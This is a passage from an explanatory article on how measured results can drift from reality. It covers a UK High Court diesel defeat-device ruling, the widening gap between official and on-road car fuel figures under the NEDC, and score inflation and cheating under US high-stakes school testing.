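Constable's list has no such device for Ford, although the official summary refers to devices in every lead manufacturer's cars. By the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 vehicles, instead of three, would have contained a prohibited device. But most of the individual allegations would have failed on either reading, often because the claimants had not proved that the device made the emission controls less effective.

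Leigh Day (2026), one of the claimants' law firms, called the result surprising given established EU case law. Its senior partner said Britain would become the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers could freely build and sell cars with such devices. That may overstate the effect on new cars, since the judgment concerns vehicles from about 2012 to 2018 and approval tests have changed greatly since then. The ruling matters a great deal for existing claims, however, and Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that it also applies to some 800,000 claims against other manufacturers.

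### Appeals and damages since July

A trial on damages was due to begin on 26 October 2026. The claimants wanted to postpone it until after an appeal. In August Constable agreed to postpone it for every lead manufacturer except Mercedes, which wanted the claims against it resolved. By early November Mercedes was arguing in court that it owed its customers nothing because they had suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

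Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). They can still apply directly to the Court of Appeal, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says they intend to. Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that the manufacturers have asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, and that the claimants have warned their insurance might not cover the bill.

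### What each reading catches and misses

Judging a device by its effect suits the aim of cleaner air, since people breathe the same NOx whatever the engineer intended. But it also catches honest compromises. Exhaust recirculation adds soot and increases fuel consumption, so an engineer who reduces it in some conditions may be making a reasonable choice. Renault's barrister told the High Court that nobody would judge an anaesthetic wholly successful if it put the patient to sleep but left her unable to walk for three weeks. The EU judges answered that legislators had already weighed the manufacturers' costs when they set the limits.

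An effect test also needs a definition of normal use, which the regulation lacks. The High Court heard four experts and spent a week of the trial on this question. At one point a barrister asked a climatologist whether driving to a second home was normal. In case a higher court prefers the wider reading, Cockerill defined normal conditions as 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to 600 metres, and engine speed and torque up to 95% of the vehicle's range. The Caddy's temperature window would also fail to cover this range, because it excluded temperatures between 3 and 15 °C. Its altitude limit of 1,000 metres would be high enough, although the EU judges objected to both limits. For such a window, the choice between effect and purpose therefore matters more than the exact definition of normal.

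Even once normal use is defined, someone has to measure how much a device reduces the effectiveness of the emission controls. Cockerill found none of the methods for isolating one device's effect on NOx entirely satisfactory.

A purpose test avoids much of this work and permits ordinary compromises. Its weakness is that a manufacturer can tune a car closely to the test without making the car recognise it. The claimants alleged that Ford, Renault and Nissan had timed the purging of their NOx storage catalysts to suit the official cycle. They said the catalyst would be empty before the test and would purge again at the best moment in the motorway section, but might rarely purge in town. The High Court held that none of these strategies was a cycle-recognition device. The American lorry engines of the 1990s, which did not need to recognise a test, might also have been lawful under a purpose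 test.

Purpose is also hard to prove, though less so than it sounds. Mercedes called none of the engineers who had worked on the cars to give evidence. It disclosed more than 670,000 documents, but only about 150 reached the trial bundles. Cockerill inferred the coolant device's purpose largely from how it worked and from the lack of a credible explanation for it. Such an inference depends on the device closely matching the test. A manufacturer that sets a wider temperature band or a longer timer keeps most of the advantage in the laboratory and leaves much weaker evidence of intent.

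The purpose test can also prohibit a device that does little harm. Cockerill was not persuaded that the coolant device had made any practical difference to NOx in the sample Mercedes, but the device was still prohibited.

The disagreement stems from uncertainty over whether the emission limits apply on the road at all. In the High Court, both sides agreed that cars of this period had to meet the limits only in the approval test. In *GSMB Invest*, the EU judges said that manufacturers must equip cars to meet them in normal use. *Case C-732/25, Volkswagen* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) records that another Austrian court has asked the EU judges to settle the point. That court also asked whether a device is illegal only if the car exceeds a limit, and whether to judge one component or the emission controls as a whole. If the limits apply on the road and illegality depends on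 exceeding them, a court could compare a car's emissions with a fixed number. Otherwise it has to decide how well the controls should have worked.

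## How did official fuel figures drift from the road without hidden software?

Between 2001 and 2017, the average official CO2 figure for new cars in the European Union fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Over the same period, the real-world gap, the percentage by which on-road fuel use or CO2 exceeds the official figure, grew from about 8% to 39%, according to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019). By these numbers, new cars' emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. The gap is nearly the same for fuel and CO2 because an engine turns almost all the carbon in its fuel into CO2.

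Manufacturers did not need a defeat device to produce this gap between official and on-road fuel figures. The ICCT (2013), the research group behind the American road tests of Volkswagen's diesels, stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested manufacturers had broken the law.

### Measuring fuel use on the NEDC

The NEDC ran a short urban sequence four times and ended with one faster stretch that briefly reached 120 km/h. The car covered about 11 km at an average of 34 km/h and stood still for almost a quarter of the time. It accelerated gently, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h from rest. The ICCT points out that the cycle's designers did not originally intend it to measure fuel consumption.

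A car on rollers meets no wind, so the rollers have to imitate the resistance it would meet on a road. The manufacturer first measures that resistance with a coast-down test on a track. A driver takes the warmed-up car to about 130 km/h, puts it in neutral and lets it slow down while instruments record its speed.

Kadijk and Ligterink (2012), in *Road load determination of passenger cars*, give the example of a 1,700 kg car that takes 8.35 seconds to slow from 125 to 115 km/h. It loses about 0.158 megajoules of kinetic energy in that time, so air and friction must be absorbing almost 19 kilowatts. The same calculation at lower speeds gives a curve, which the tester fits with the equation

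F = a + bv + cv²

where F is the resisting force in newtons and v is the speed in km/h. For this car, a is 114.22, b is 0.3861 and c is 0.0281. At 120 km/h the force is about 565 newtons, and most of it is air resistance, which grows with the square of the speed. At 20 km/h the force is only 133 newtons, of which 114 are the constant a, mainly the rolling resistance of the tyres. A manufacturer could therefore gain a good deal on the slow NEDC by making the car roll more easily.

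The laboratory sets its rollers to match this curve. If the coast-down result is too low, every later test with the same settings will understate the car's fuel use, even one by an independent laboratory.

### What the rules allowed

Manufacturers ran the NEDC themselves or paid an outside laboratory to do it. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, note that the European rules did not expressly forbid manufacturers to modify the car they submitted. According to press and industry accounts, manufacturers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and taped over the seams in the bodywork to reduce air resistance. The rollers simulated the car's weight in steps of roughly 110 kg, so removing a few kilograms from a car near a boundary could move it into a lighter class.

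Manufacturers could also improve their fuel figures by choosing tyres with low rolling resistance and pumping them up harder than the handbook recommended. The Committee on Climate Change, Britain's official climate adviser, says in its article *Vehicle emissions testing* that they could bake the tyres or shave them down before the test. Mechanics could align the wheels to roll as freely as possible and make sure the brakes did not rub.

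The choice of track mattered too. The rules required coast-down runs in opposite directions, which cancels out the wind. But Kadijk and Ligterink recommended also requiring one run to go uphill and the other downhill, which suggests that a manufacturer could find a track where both runs went downhill. Most manufacturers also tested in warm weather, at 25 to 35 °C, although they had to correct the result to standard conditions.

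Before the laboratory test, a manufacturer could fully charge the battery so that the engine did less work driving the alternator. The electricity already in the battery did not count as fuel. The car also had to stand in the laboratory until it reached room temperature, and the manufacturer could choose the warm end of the permitted range, which kept the oil thinner and reduced friction at the start. Air conditioning and other accessories stayed off throughout the test.

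The driver could stray from the speed schedule by up to 2 km/h, which allowed slightly gentler driving. After the test, the manufacturer could declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one.

Engineers could add technology that suited the test cycle, as well as tuning the engine to it. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car stands still, saves more fuel in a test with a lot of idling than on a motorway.

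Kadijk and Ligterink, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how much the leeway in the coast-down test affected the results by repeating it on eight cars, most of them from a rental fleet. They used the recommended tyre pressures and ordinary wheel settings. For the six recent cars, resistance weighted for the speeds in the NEDC averaged 37% higher than the manufacturers had reported.

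They then tested five of these cars on rollers. Even with the manufacturers' own resistance settings, the cars emitted 12% more CO2 than their official figures, and with the realistic settings they emitted 23% more. At 23%, a car officially rated at 130 g/km would produce about 160 g/km on the same cycle. In a later test programme, TNO (2016) again found a difference of 20 g/km between official figures and independent NEDC tests, before counting the effects of tyres and weight.

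### How large was the drift?

The ICCT has been tracking the gap since 2012, and its estimates have changed somewhat between editions.

| Edition | Gap for 2001 cars | Gap at end of period or peak | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7% | 21% (2010) | Spritmonitor.de |
| November 2017 | 9% | 42% | Several sources, eight countries |
| January 2019 | 8% | 39% (2017) | 15 sources, eight countries |
| June 2026 | 4% | 37% (2016) | Spritmonitor.de |

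Aistrop (2017) reported the November 2017 figures for the car-sales site Auto Trader. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) has the newest series. For cars of the NEDC period, it relies entirely on Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers, mostly of private cars, record their mileage and fuel. The 2019 edition also used data from company fleets and gave company and private cars equal weight. Company-car drivers have less reason to save fuel and drive more at motorway speeds. Their gap in 2017 was 42%, compared with 36% for private cars.

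The 2019 edition gave 7% for Spritmonitor.de alone, so the choice of data does not explain why the estimate for 2001 is now so low. Díaz and colleagues also changed the factors for converting fuel into CO2 and the rule for discarding implausible entries, which may explain the remaining difference. All three later editions put the growth between 31 and 33 percentage points.

The growth of the gap is also more informative than its size, which depends heavily on how people drive. In 2016 the Spanish car website km77.com lowered the top speed in its road test to 120 km/h. For cars it tested under both methods, the gap was 18 points smaller at the lower speed.

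### Which kinds of slack mattered most?

Researchers have divided up the gap in different ways. For the European Commission, Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions*, attributed it to four causes of similar size:

- differences in weather, driving and the weight of the car
- equipment and other factors that the test left out
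- optimised testing within the permitted limits
- technology that worked especially well on the NEDC

Only the last two had grown since 2007, so they were behind the widening of the gap.

The British consultancy Element Energy and the ICCT gave far more weight to the way manufacturers ran the test. They estimated the effect of each factor with the help of vehicle-testing experts and added the effects together. *Mind the Gap 2015* (2015), a report by Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, gives their results. Slack in the test procedure added 5 percentage points to the gap between official and road figures in 2002, 15 in 2010 and 24 in 2014. Equipment switched off during the test contributed about 8 points by 2014, and technology that did better in the test than on the road contributed only about 3.

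These estimates add up to 35 points, which matches the gap in drivers' own records for 2014. The match supports the total more than the individual estimates, because one that was too high for tyres could cancel out one that was too low for stop-start systems. Ligterink and colleagues avoided evidence about particular models and tricks, since it might not apply to the whole fleet. They concluded that improper use of the slack did not explain most of the gap. Both studies report that manufacturers had increasingly optimised their testing, but they differ on how much technology mattered.

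### Dutch fuel cards and the change in policy

Reynaert and Sallee used data from Travelcard, a Dutch company whose fuel cards go mainly to drivers of company cars. When drivers fill up, they swipe the card and type in the car's mileage. Dividing the litres bought by the distance driven since the last fill-up gives the car's actual fuel consumption.

Reynaert and Sallee obtained records of 66 million visits to fuel stations between January 2004 and May 2015. Drivers often mistyped the mileage, so the researchers removed the unreliable entries. This left 24 million purchases by about 266,000 drivers, in more than 2,500 types of car. The researchers compared each purchase with the car's official rating and grouped the cars by the year each version first appeared.

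The gap stayed between 12% and 20% for cars released from 1998 to 2006, then rose to almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured gains since the change in policy were false. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* gives a similar share, two thirds, for the ICCT's data since 2001.

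Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel rating, although manufacturers had to show it on labels and in advertisements. That year the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limit became law in 2009 and was phased in between 2012 and 2015. France and Spain introduced CO2-based taxes in 2008, followed by Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010. No manufacturer met the EU limit when it was announced, and a manufacturer that left its cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

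The NEDC stayed the same throughout, and manufacturers had known its rules for years. They now had much more to gain from a low result, so the timing points to gaming. The gap grew for all ten brands with the most data, and the spread between car types did not widen. This is consistent with a limit on fleet averages, because a lower rating on any model helped meet the limit, and a method for preparing one test car would usually work for others.

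Competition probably added to the pressure to game the test. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a manufacturer that stayed honest while its rivals cheated lost about 10% of its profits without a CO2 limit and 16% with one.

### Did something else cause the gap to grow?

Reynaert and Sallee compared cars from different release years on the road at the same time, such as 2008 and 2009 models driven in 2010. The newer cars had larger gaps between official and on-road fuel use. A general shift to less economical driving would not explain this, because it would have raised fuel use in cars of every age. The Swiss motoring association Touring Club Schweiz has used professional drivers since 1996 and says their driving has not changed. It tests only about 20 cars a year, but the gap it measured rose from around zero to 35% by 2017.

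The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a new version of a model, which needed a new approval test. Transport & Environment reports that the Volkswagen Golf's gap rose from 22% in 2012 to 41% in 2014, after a new version came out at the end of 2012. A general change in driving habits is unlikely to explain a jump that coincided with a new version.

Company-car drivers are not typical, and Reynaert and Sallee could not test directly whether they drive differently from other people. Their driving could make the Dutch gap too large in every year, but it would explain the increase only if they had become steadily less typical. The gap for private cars in the ICCT's data shows the same upward trend. Spritmonitor.de's users are volunteers, but their results agree with those of the German Mobility Panel, a survey designed to represent the whole population.

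Reynaert and Sallee also considered whether older cars are driven differently. When they allowed for a car's age, the estimated rise in the gap by 2014 fell from 41 to 34 points, which is still large. They also tested whether people drive less carefully when fuel costs them less per kilometre. If so, the gap should be larger and grow faster for diesels, which are more efficient, but they found no such pattern. This check is less convincing than the others because Tietge and colleagues did find larger gaps for diesels.

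Of the explanations other than gaming, changes in car technology are the hardest to rule out. Ligterink and colleagues argue that the gap was small in earlier years only because errors in the NEDC happened to cancel out. The test overstated the fuel that cars use while idling and warming up, but understated the effects of high speeds and cold weather. An engineer who honestly reduced fuel use at idle would upset that balance and widen the gap. Reynaert and Sallee count technology chosen for the test cycle as gaming, so their 65% may include some cases of this kind.

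The coast-down results suggest that technology was only part of the cause. Kadijk and Ligterink also tested older versions of two of their models. Realistic resistance was 19% above the official value for these older versions and 37% above it for the newer cars. A car coasts down in neutral, so neither stop-start systems nor better engines could have widened this gap. Two models are a small sample, but the result agrees with the fleet data.

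The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption stopped growing after 2015. Manufacturers had met the 2015 CO2 target two years early and did not face the next one until 2020. Tietge and colleagues suggest this as one reason, but manufacturers may also have run out of room to exploit the test or become more cautious after the Volkswagen scandal. Buyers were also turning away from diesels.

### Tax thresholds in Japan

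Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive, partly because Europe offered no good comparison group, since the EU limit took effect gradually and applied to every manufacturer's whole fleet. Japan's rules are easier to study because they set fixed thresholds, and cars that reach them can qualify for tax breaks.

Suppose buyers get a tax break on any car rated at 20 km per litre or better (the number is invented). A manufacturer whose car would score 19.8 without any adjustment to the test can gain a lot from a small one, but a car that would score 21 already qualifies. If manufacturers respond to the incentive, cars that just qualify should perform worse on the road, relative to their ratings, than cars that just miss.

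The economist Shinsuke Tanaka used these thresholds in a 2017 study and found evidence that manufacturers had gamed the ratings, according to Reynaert and Sallee. Driving habits are unlikely to explain a difference between cars on either side of a threshold, since those cars share the same roads, weather and fuel prices.

### When manufacturers reported false figures

In April 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had falsified the fuel-economy data for 625,000 small cars in Japan, most of which Nissan had sold under its own name. Mitsubishi had reported lower resistance than its coast-down tests supported. Nissan discovered the problem when it measured the cars itself. Mitsubishi also admitted that since 1991 it had used a coast-down method that broke Japanese rules.

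Hyundai and Kia's case in the United States was closer to the line between exploiting the test rules and breaking them. In November 2012, after the EPA had checked some of their cars, the two companies lowered the official fuel economy of about 900,000 vehicles. The US government alleged that they had selected favourable coast-down results from many runs instead of averaging them all. The companies blamed procedural errors. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty and give up emission credits worth more than $200 million, without admitting liability.

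Both cases involved the resistance settings, which testers use without checking in an ordinary retest on rollers. Choosing a warm day or a smooth track changes the car's actual performance in the test, but a manufacturer that selects only the best runs, or alters the results afterwards, reports a performance that its own measurements do not support.

### Why buyers may have gained

Transport & Environment accuses manufacturers of cheating their customers. It estimates that gaming saved the industry at least €7 billion, while drivers of a single year's new cars would pay around €35 billion more for fuel over the cars' lifetimes than the official figures implied. Reynaert and Sallee asked instead whether buyers would have been better off if manufacturers had complied honestly, and concluded that they probably would not.

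Gaming misleads buyers about running costs, so some choose the wrong car or buy one when they otherwise would not. It can also raise or lower prices. Manufacturers can charge more for a car that seems economical if there is no CO2 limit. Under a limit, gaming lets them avoid some of the cost of honest compliance and pass part of the saving on to buyers.

The researchers simulated the Dutch car market of 2007, assuming that gaming lowered every car's official figure by 5% and that buyers didn't know. The table shows the average effect of gaming per household in three situations.

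| Situation | Effect of misled choices | Effect of prices | Net effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CO2 limit | −€17 | −€7 | −€24 |
| 5% cut required, honest makers would change prices to sell more efficient cars | −€17 | +€232 | +€215 |
| 5% cut required, honest makers would add cheap fuel-saving technology | −€17 | −€358 | −€375 |

In the second situation, honest compliance would have raised the median price of a car by €1,860, so buyers gained when manufacturers avoided it. In the third, the technology would have saved drivers more in fuel than it added to the price, and gaming deprived them of that saving. The surprising result therefore depends on honest compliance leaving buyers worse off. Reynaert and Sallee thought this was likely in Europe, though engineers' estimates of the technology's cost suggested otherwise.

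None of these figures includes the damage from CO2, most of which falls on other people and later generations. In the second situation, gaming raised average emissions per car by about 6% compared with honest compliance and also increased the number of cars sold. If regulators set the limit at the right level, gaming must leave society worse off. It could help only if the limit was too strict. In this simulation, the required price changes would be worthwhile only if avoiding a tonne of CO2 was worth €286, which is more than most estimates.

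In the seminar slides *Reducing Emissions in Transportation*, Reynaert (2022) compared a case in which manufacturers achieved 70% of their compliance through gaming with one in which they used only technology. Buyers lost about 40% less with gaming, before counting environmental benefits. But emissions fell by 4.6% instead of 12.6%, and the net benefit to society was less than a third as large. When he assumed that buyers also believed the official figures, the policy left society worse off overall.

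## How much of the rise in high-stakes school scores was real learning?

In the American states and cities researchers have studied most closely, scores on high-stakes school tests rose several times as much as scores on other tests of the same subjects. Much of that difference was score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the knowledge they are meant to measure. Pupils also learned more, mainly in mathematics and mainly in the early grades.

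### From monitoring to sanctions

Between the Second World War and the 1960s, most achievement tests in American schools had no serious consequences for pupils or teachers. *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability* (Koretz, 1996) describes how that changed. In the 1970s many states began to require pupils to pass a basic skills test to graduate. In the 1980s the pressure shifted towards teachers and schools, though often it was only publicity, such as a district publishing every school's scores.

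By the 2001–02 school year, nearly all states issued report cards on their schools, 18 offered financial rewards, and 20 imposed sanctions, according to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*.

Congress then extended sanctions to the whole country with the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) explains how the law worked. Each state set yearly targets for the share of pupils who scored "proficient" in reading and mathematics, rising to 100% by 2014. A school had to meet the targets both for all its pupils and for each large enough group, such as pupils from poor families or those still learning English. A school that kept missing them first had to let pupils transfer, then had to pay for tutoring, and could eventually be closed or taken over by the state.

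The 100% target was unrealistic, and in 2011 the federal government began exempting states from it. A 2015 law kept the testing but focused intervention on the lowest-scoring 5% of schools and on high schools with low graduation rates.

### Checking a state test against NAEP

A state's own scores cannot show how much of a gain is specific to the state's test. Researchers need an audit test to measure this, and they have mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know, begun in 1969.

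Teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP, which tests only a sample of pupils and reports no results for individual pupils or schools. For its first two decades it reported none for states either. Preparing would also have been difficult, because each pupil answers a random part of a large pool of questions, many of the questions change from one round to the next, and the organisers publish only those they will not use again.

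To compare gains on tests with different scales, researchers usually divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. If the standard deviation is 40 points and the average rises by 10, the gain is 0.25 standard deviations. For comparison, teaching pupils in small classes raised third-grade reading scores in Tennessee by about that much.

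Comparing pass rates is less reliable, because the result depends on where each test's pass mark is (Thiessen, Magda and Ho, 2008, *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*). Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.2 standard deviations. If the pass mark was at the old average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 58%. If it was two standard deviations higher, the pass rate rises only from 2.3% to 3.6%. Two tests with different pass marks could therefore show different gains in pass rates even if pupils made the same progress on both.

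NAEP and a state test also cover slightly different material. If their results diverge, the state's pupils may have made progress in something that NAEP barely tests.

### A district that changed its test

The audit test in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was one that the pupils' own district had used a few years earlier. The district, which the researchers agreed not to name, was large, urban and poor, and its teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, and then it switched to a rival product, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, whose teachers no longer had any reason to prepare them for it.

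The table shows mathematics scores for the median school in school years and months. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which was the national average for the time of year when the district tested.

| Year | Test | Had teachers prepared pupils for it? | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Hardly, it was new | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Yes | 4.3 |
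| 1990 | C | No longer | 3.83 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, and recovered as teachers got to know the new one. On the old test, the median school had fallen from the 65th national percentile to the 48th, even though the published figures made the schools appear to be improving.

Test C's original norms were also older and easier to beat than Test B's. On newer norms, the 1990 score on Test C was 3.7, the same as the district's score when Test B was unfamiliar. This comparison is approximate because the two tests came from different publishers, but it gives no sign that pupils' general knowledge of mathematics improved in those three years.

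Some pupils took both tests in 1990. Their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The vocabulary scores were at the 48th and 35th percentiles, and the gap was smaller in reading, at the 42nd and 38th. The gap also varied a great deal between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower.

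Low motivation is unlikely to explain the poor results on Test C, even though that test didn't count. The researchers gave about 135 other pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. This test didn't count either, but the pupils scored within one month, or two percentile points, of their results on the official test. They also seem to have learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, they had taken the official test a few weeks earlier, and the practice may have hidden a small drop.

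The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used other formats, including open questions. They trialled it in two other districts so that they could adjust for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on this test than on Test B in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading. All these results come from third-graders in one district, but few later studies could check for motivation so directly.

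### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Some reformers blamed multiple-choice tests for these problems and proposed tests "worth teaching to". Kentucky was one of several states that tried this in the 1990s, and its new tests relied heavily on written answers. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers statewide could together earn millions of dollars in bonuses for good results, while schools that did badly could face outside intervention. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that by late 1997 scores had risen in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools.

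Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined these gains in a 1998 study for the research organisation RAND, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*. In two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. In mathematics, pupils improved on both tests, but their gains were about four times as large on the state test. Koretz wrote in *Education Week* in 2008 that some of the most serious known cases of score inflation came from Kentucky, although the state had based its test on its own curriculum standards.

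Kentucky's teachers also attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills, according to a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that schools had kept more pupils with disabilities out of the sample, but *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher who adjusted for this still found a gain. Pupils had therefore made some real progress, but it came years after the state's own scores had shown a much larger improvement.

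Gains in Texas were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the state test results with NAEP results. The table shows their reading figures beside Kentucky's, in standard deviations. The ranges for Texas cover different ethnic groups.

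| Pupils and period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | about 0.75 | about 0 |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | about 0.6 | about 0.17 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | about 0.5 | about 0.13 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

Texas's reading gain on NAEP was also close to the national gain, so much of it might have happened without the state's testing policy. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national improvement, though scores on the state test rose even more.

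The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black pupils. On the state test the gap narrowed, and by 1998 it was about half as large as the gap on NAEP, which had widened slightly. Part of this difference may have arisen because the state test was easy, and pupils who already score near the maximum cannot improve much. But scores could also have been inflated more in schools with many poor and minority pupils, where teachers reported doing more test preparation.

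Klein and colleagues had become suspicious after testing about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Normally, schools that do well on one test do well on others. These schools' averages on three outside tests of science and mathematics were closely related, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, but their averages on the state test were almost unrelated to any of the three. Individual pupils who did well on the state test still tended to do well on the others. Differences in how much each school prepared for the state test could produce this pattern, but the researchers warned that 20 schools from one part of Texas might be unusual.

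Chicago was the first large city district to adopt a comprehensive accountability system, according to the economist Brian Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago* in Education Next. From 1996, pupils in certain grades needed a minimum score to move up, and the district could put low-scoring schools on probation. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that reading and mathematics scores then rose sharply compared with both earlier trends and other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils made no such gain on Illinois's low-stakes state test. The pattern of answers suggested that much of the rise came from skills specific to the district's test and from greater effort by pupils.

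Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, later compared state tests with NAEP more widely and reported considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

### Where the extra points came from

Teachers can raise scores by spending more time on what the test covers. In several surveys, many admitted taking time from other important parts of the curriculum. Their pupils may learn just as much in total, like the pupil in the 100-topic example who learned only tested topics, but their scores then overstate how much of the subject they know.

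Elementary teachers usually teach one class most subjects, so they can also take time away from whole subjects. Some in one district cut back on science because it wasn't tested. Kentucky tested some subjects in fourth grade and others in fifth, which unintentionally created a good way to observe this. The RAND study *Unintended Consequences of Test-Based Accountability When Testing in "Milepost" Grades* (2003) found that teachers gave more time to the subjects the state tested in their own grade.

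Coaching pupils on the form of the questions works only if the test looks much the same every year. Texas published its questions after each round and replaced them, but the new ones resembled the old in wording, graphics and content. Some schools hired outside contractors to help teachers or pupils prepare. How much predictable questions inflate scores is a separate question.

Coaching can turn into teaching the answers. In the early 1980s a court ordered a California district to raise scores in schools with many minority pupils. The district built its new vocabulary lessons largely around the words in the test and their synonyms. A review found that these lessons had compromised well over half of the vocabulary test, and that pupils gained much less on another version.

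A school can also raise its average by changing who takes the test. If 25 pupils average 60 points and the two weakest score 20 each, excluding those two raises the average to 63.5 without anyone learning more. Schools can exclude pupils by classifying them as disabled or by keeping them in a lower grade for another year. Both practices increased in Texas during the 1990s, so even the state's modest gains on NAEP may slightly overstate what pupils learned.

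No Child Left Behind required at least 95% of each group to take the tests, which limited how many pupils schools could exclude. But its pass mark gave schools a reason to concentrate on pupils just below it. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school where 50 of 100 pupils are proficient and the target is 75%. Under a provision called Safe Harbor, the school could satisfy the law by cutting the number below the pass mark by a tenth, which means getting five more pupils over it. In California, an added allowance for statistical error reduced that to two. Helping a pupil far below the mark would not help the school satisfy the law that year.

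Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach looked for this effect in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared pupils tested after the accountability reforms with earlier pupils who had started with similar scores. Pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better after the reforms, but the weakest did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The extra learning in the middle may have been real, but a school's pass rate could rise a lot while its weakest pupils gained nothing.

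Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes that showed two signs of cheating together. The first was a large jump in scores that disappeared the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. An excellent teacher can also produce a jump, but her pupils should keep most of what they learned. The second was a suspicious pattern in the answer sheets, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Two pupils guessing at six questions with four options each have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching on all six.

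They estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4–5% of classrooms. The true share was probably higher, because their method would miss teachers who changed answers more carefully. The district later retested some classes under outside supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes but stayed high in classes that had done well without raising suspicion.

In Atlanta, cheating was much more organised. State investigators reported in 2011 that 178 teachers and principals at 44 schools had taken part. Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, says the cheating went on for ten years before anyone responsible tried to stop it, and that security consultants repeatedly cleared the district.

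Nobody knows how common cheating is nationally. In Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, Koretz mentions confirmed cases in roughly 20 districts and suspicious scores in about 200 others. The country has 13,000 districts and little monitoring. He also cites a Kentucky study in which between 9% and 36% of teachers reported various forms of cheating at their own schools.

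### Are the stakes to blame, or poor security?

Richard Phelps has criticised this research for many years. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (Nonpartisan Education Review), he accepts that score inflation is real and common, but he blames lax security and denies that high stakes cause it.

Phelps's main example is the "Lake Wobegon" affair, named after a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to score above the national average. This was partly innocent, because publishers compared pupils with a sample tested years earlier, and most states could beat it if pupils everywhere had improved since. But districts also ran these tests themselves and often used the same questions year after year. Phelps points out that the tests had no formal consequences, and says that university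 entrance and professional licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security, show no inflation.

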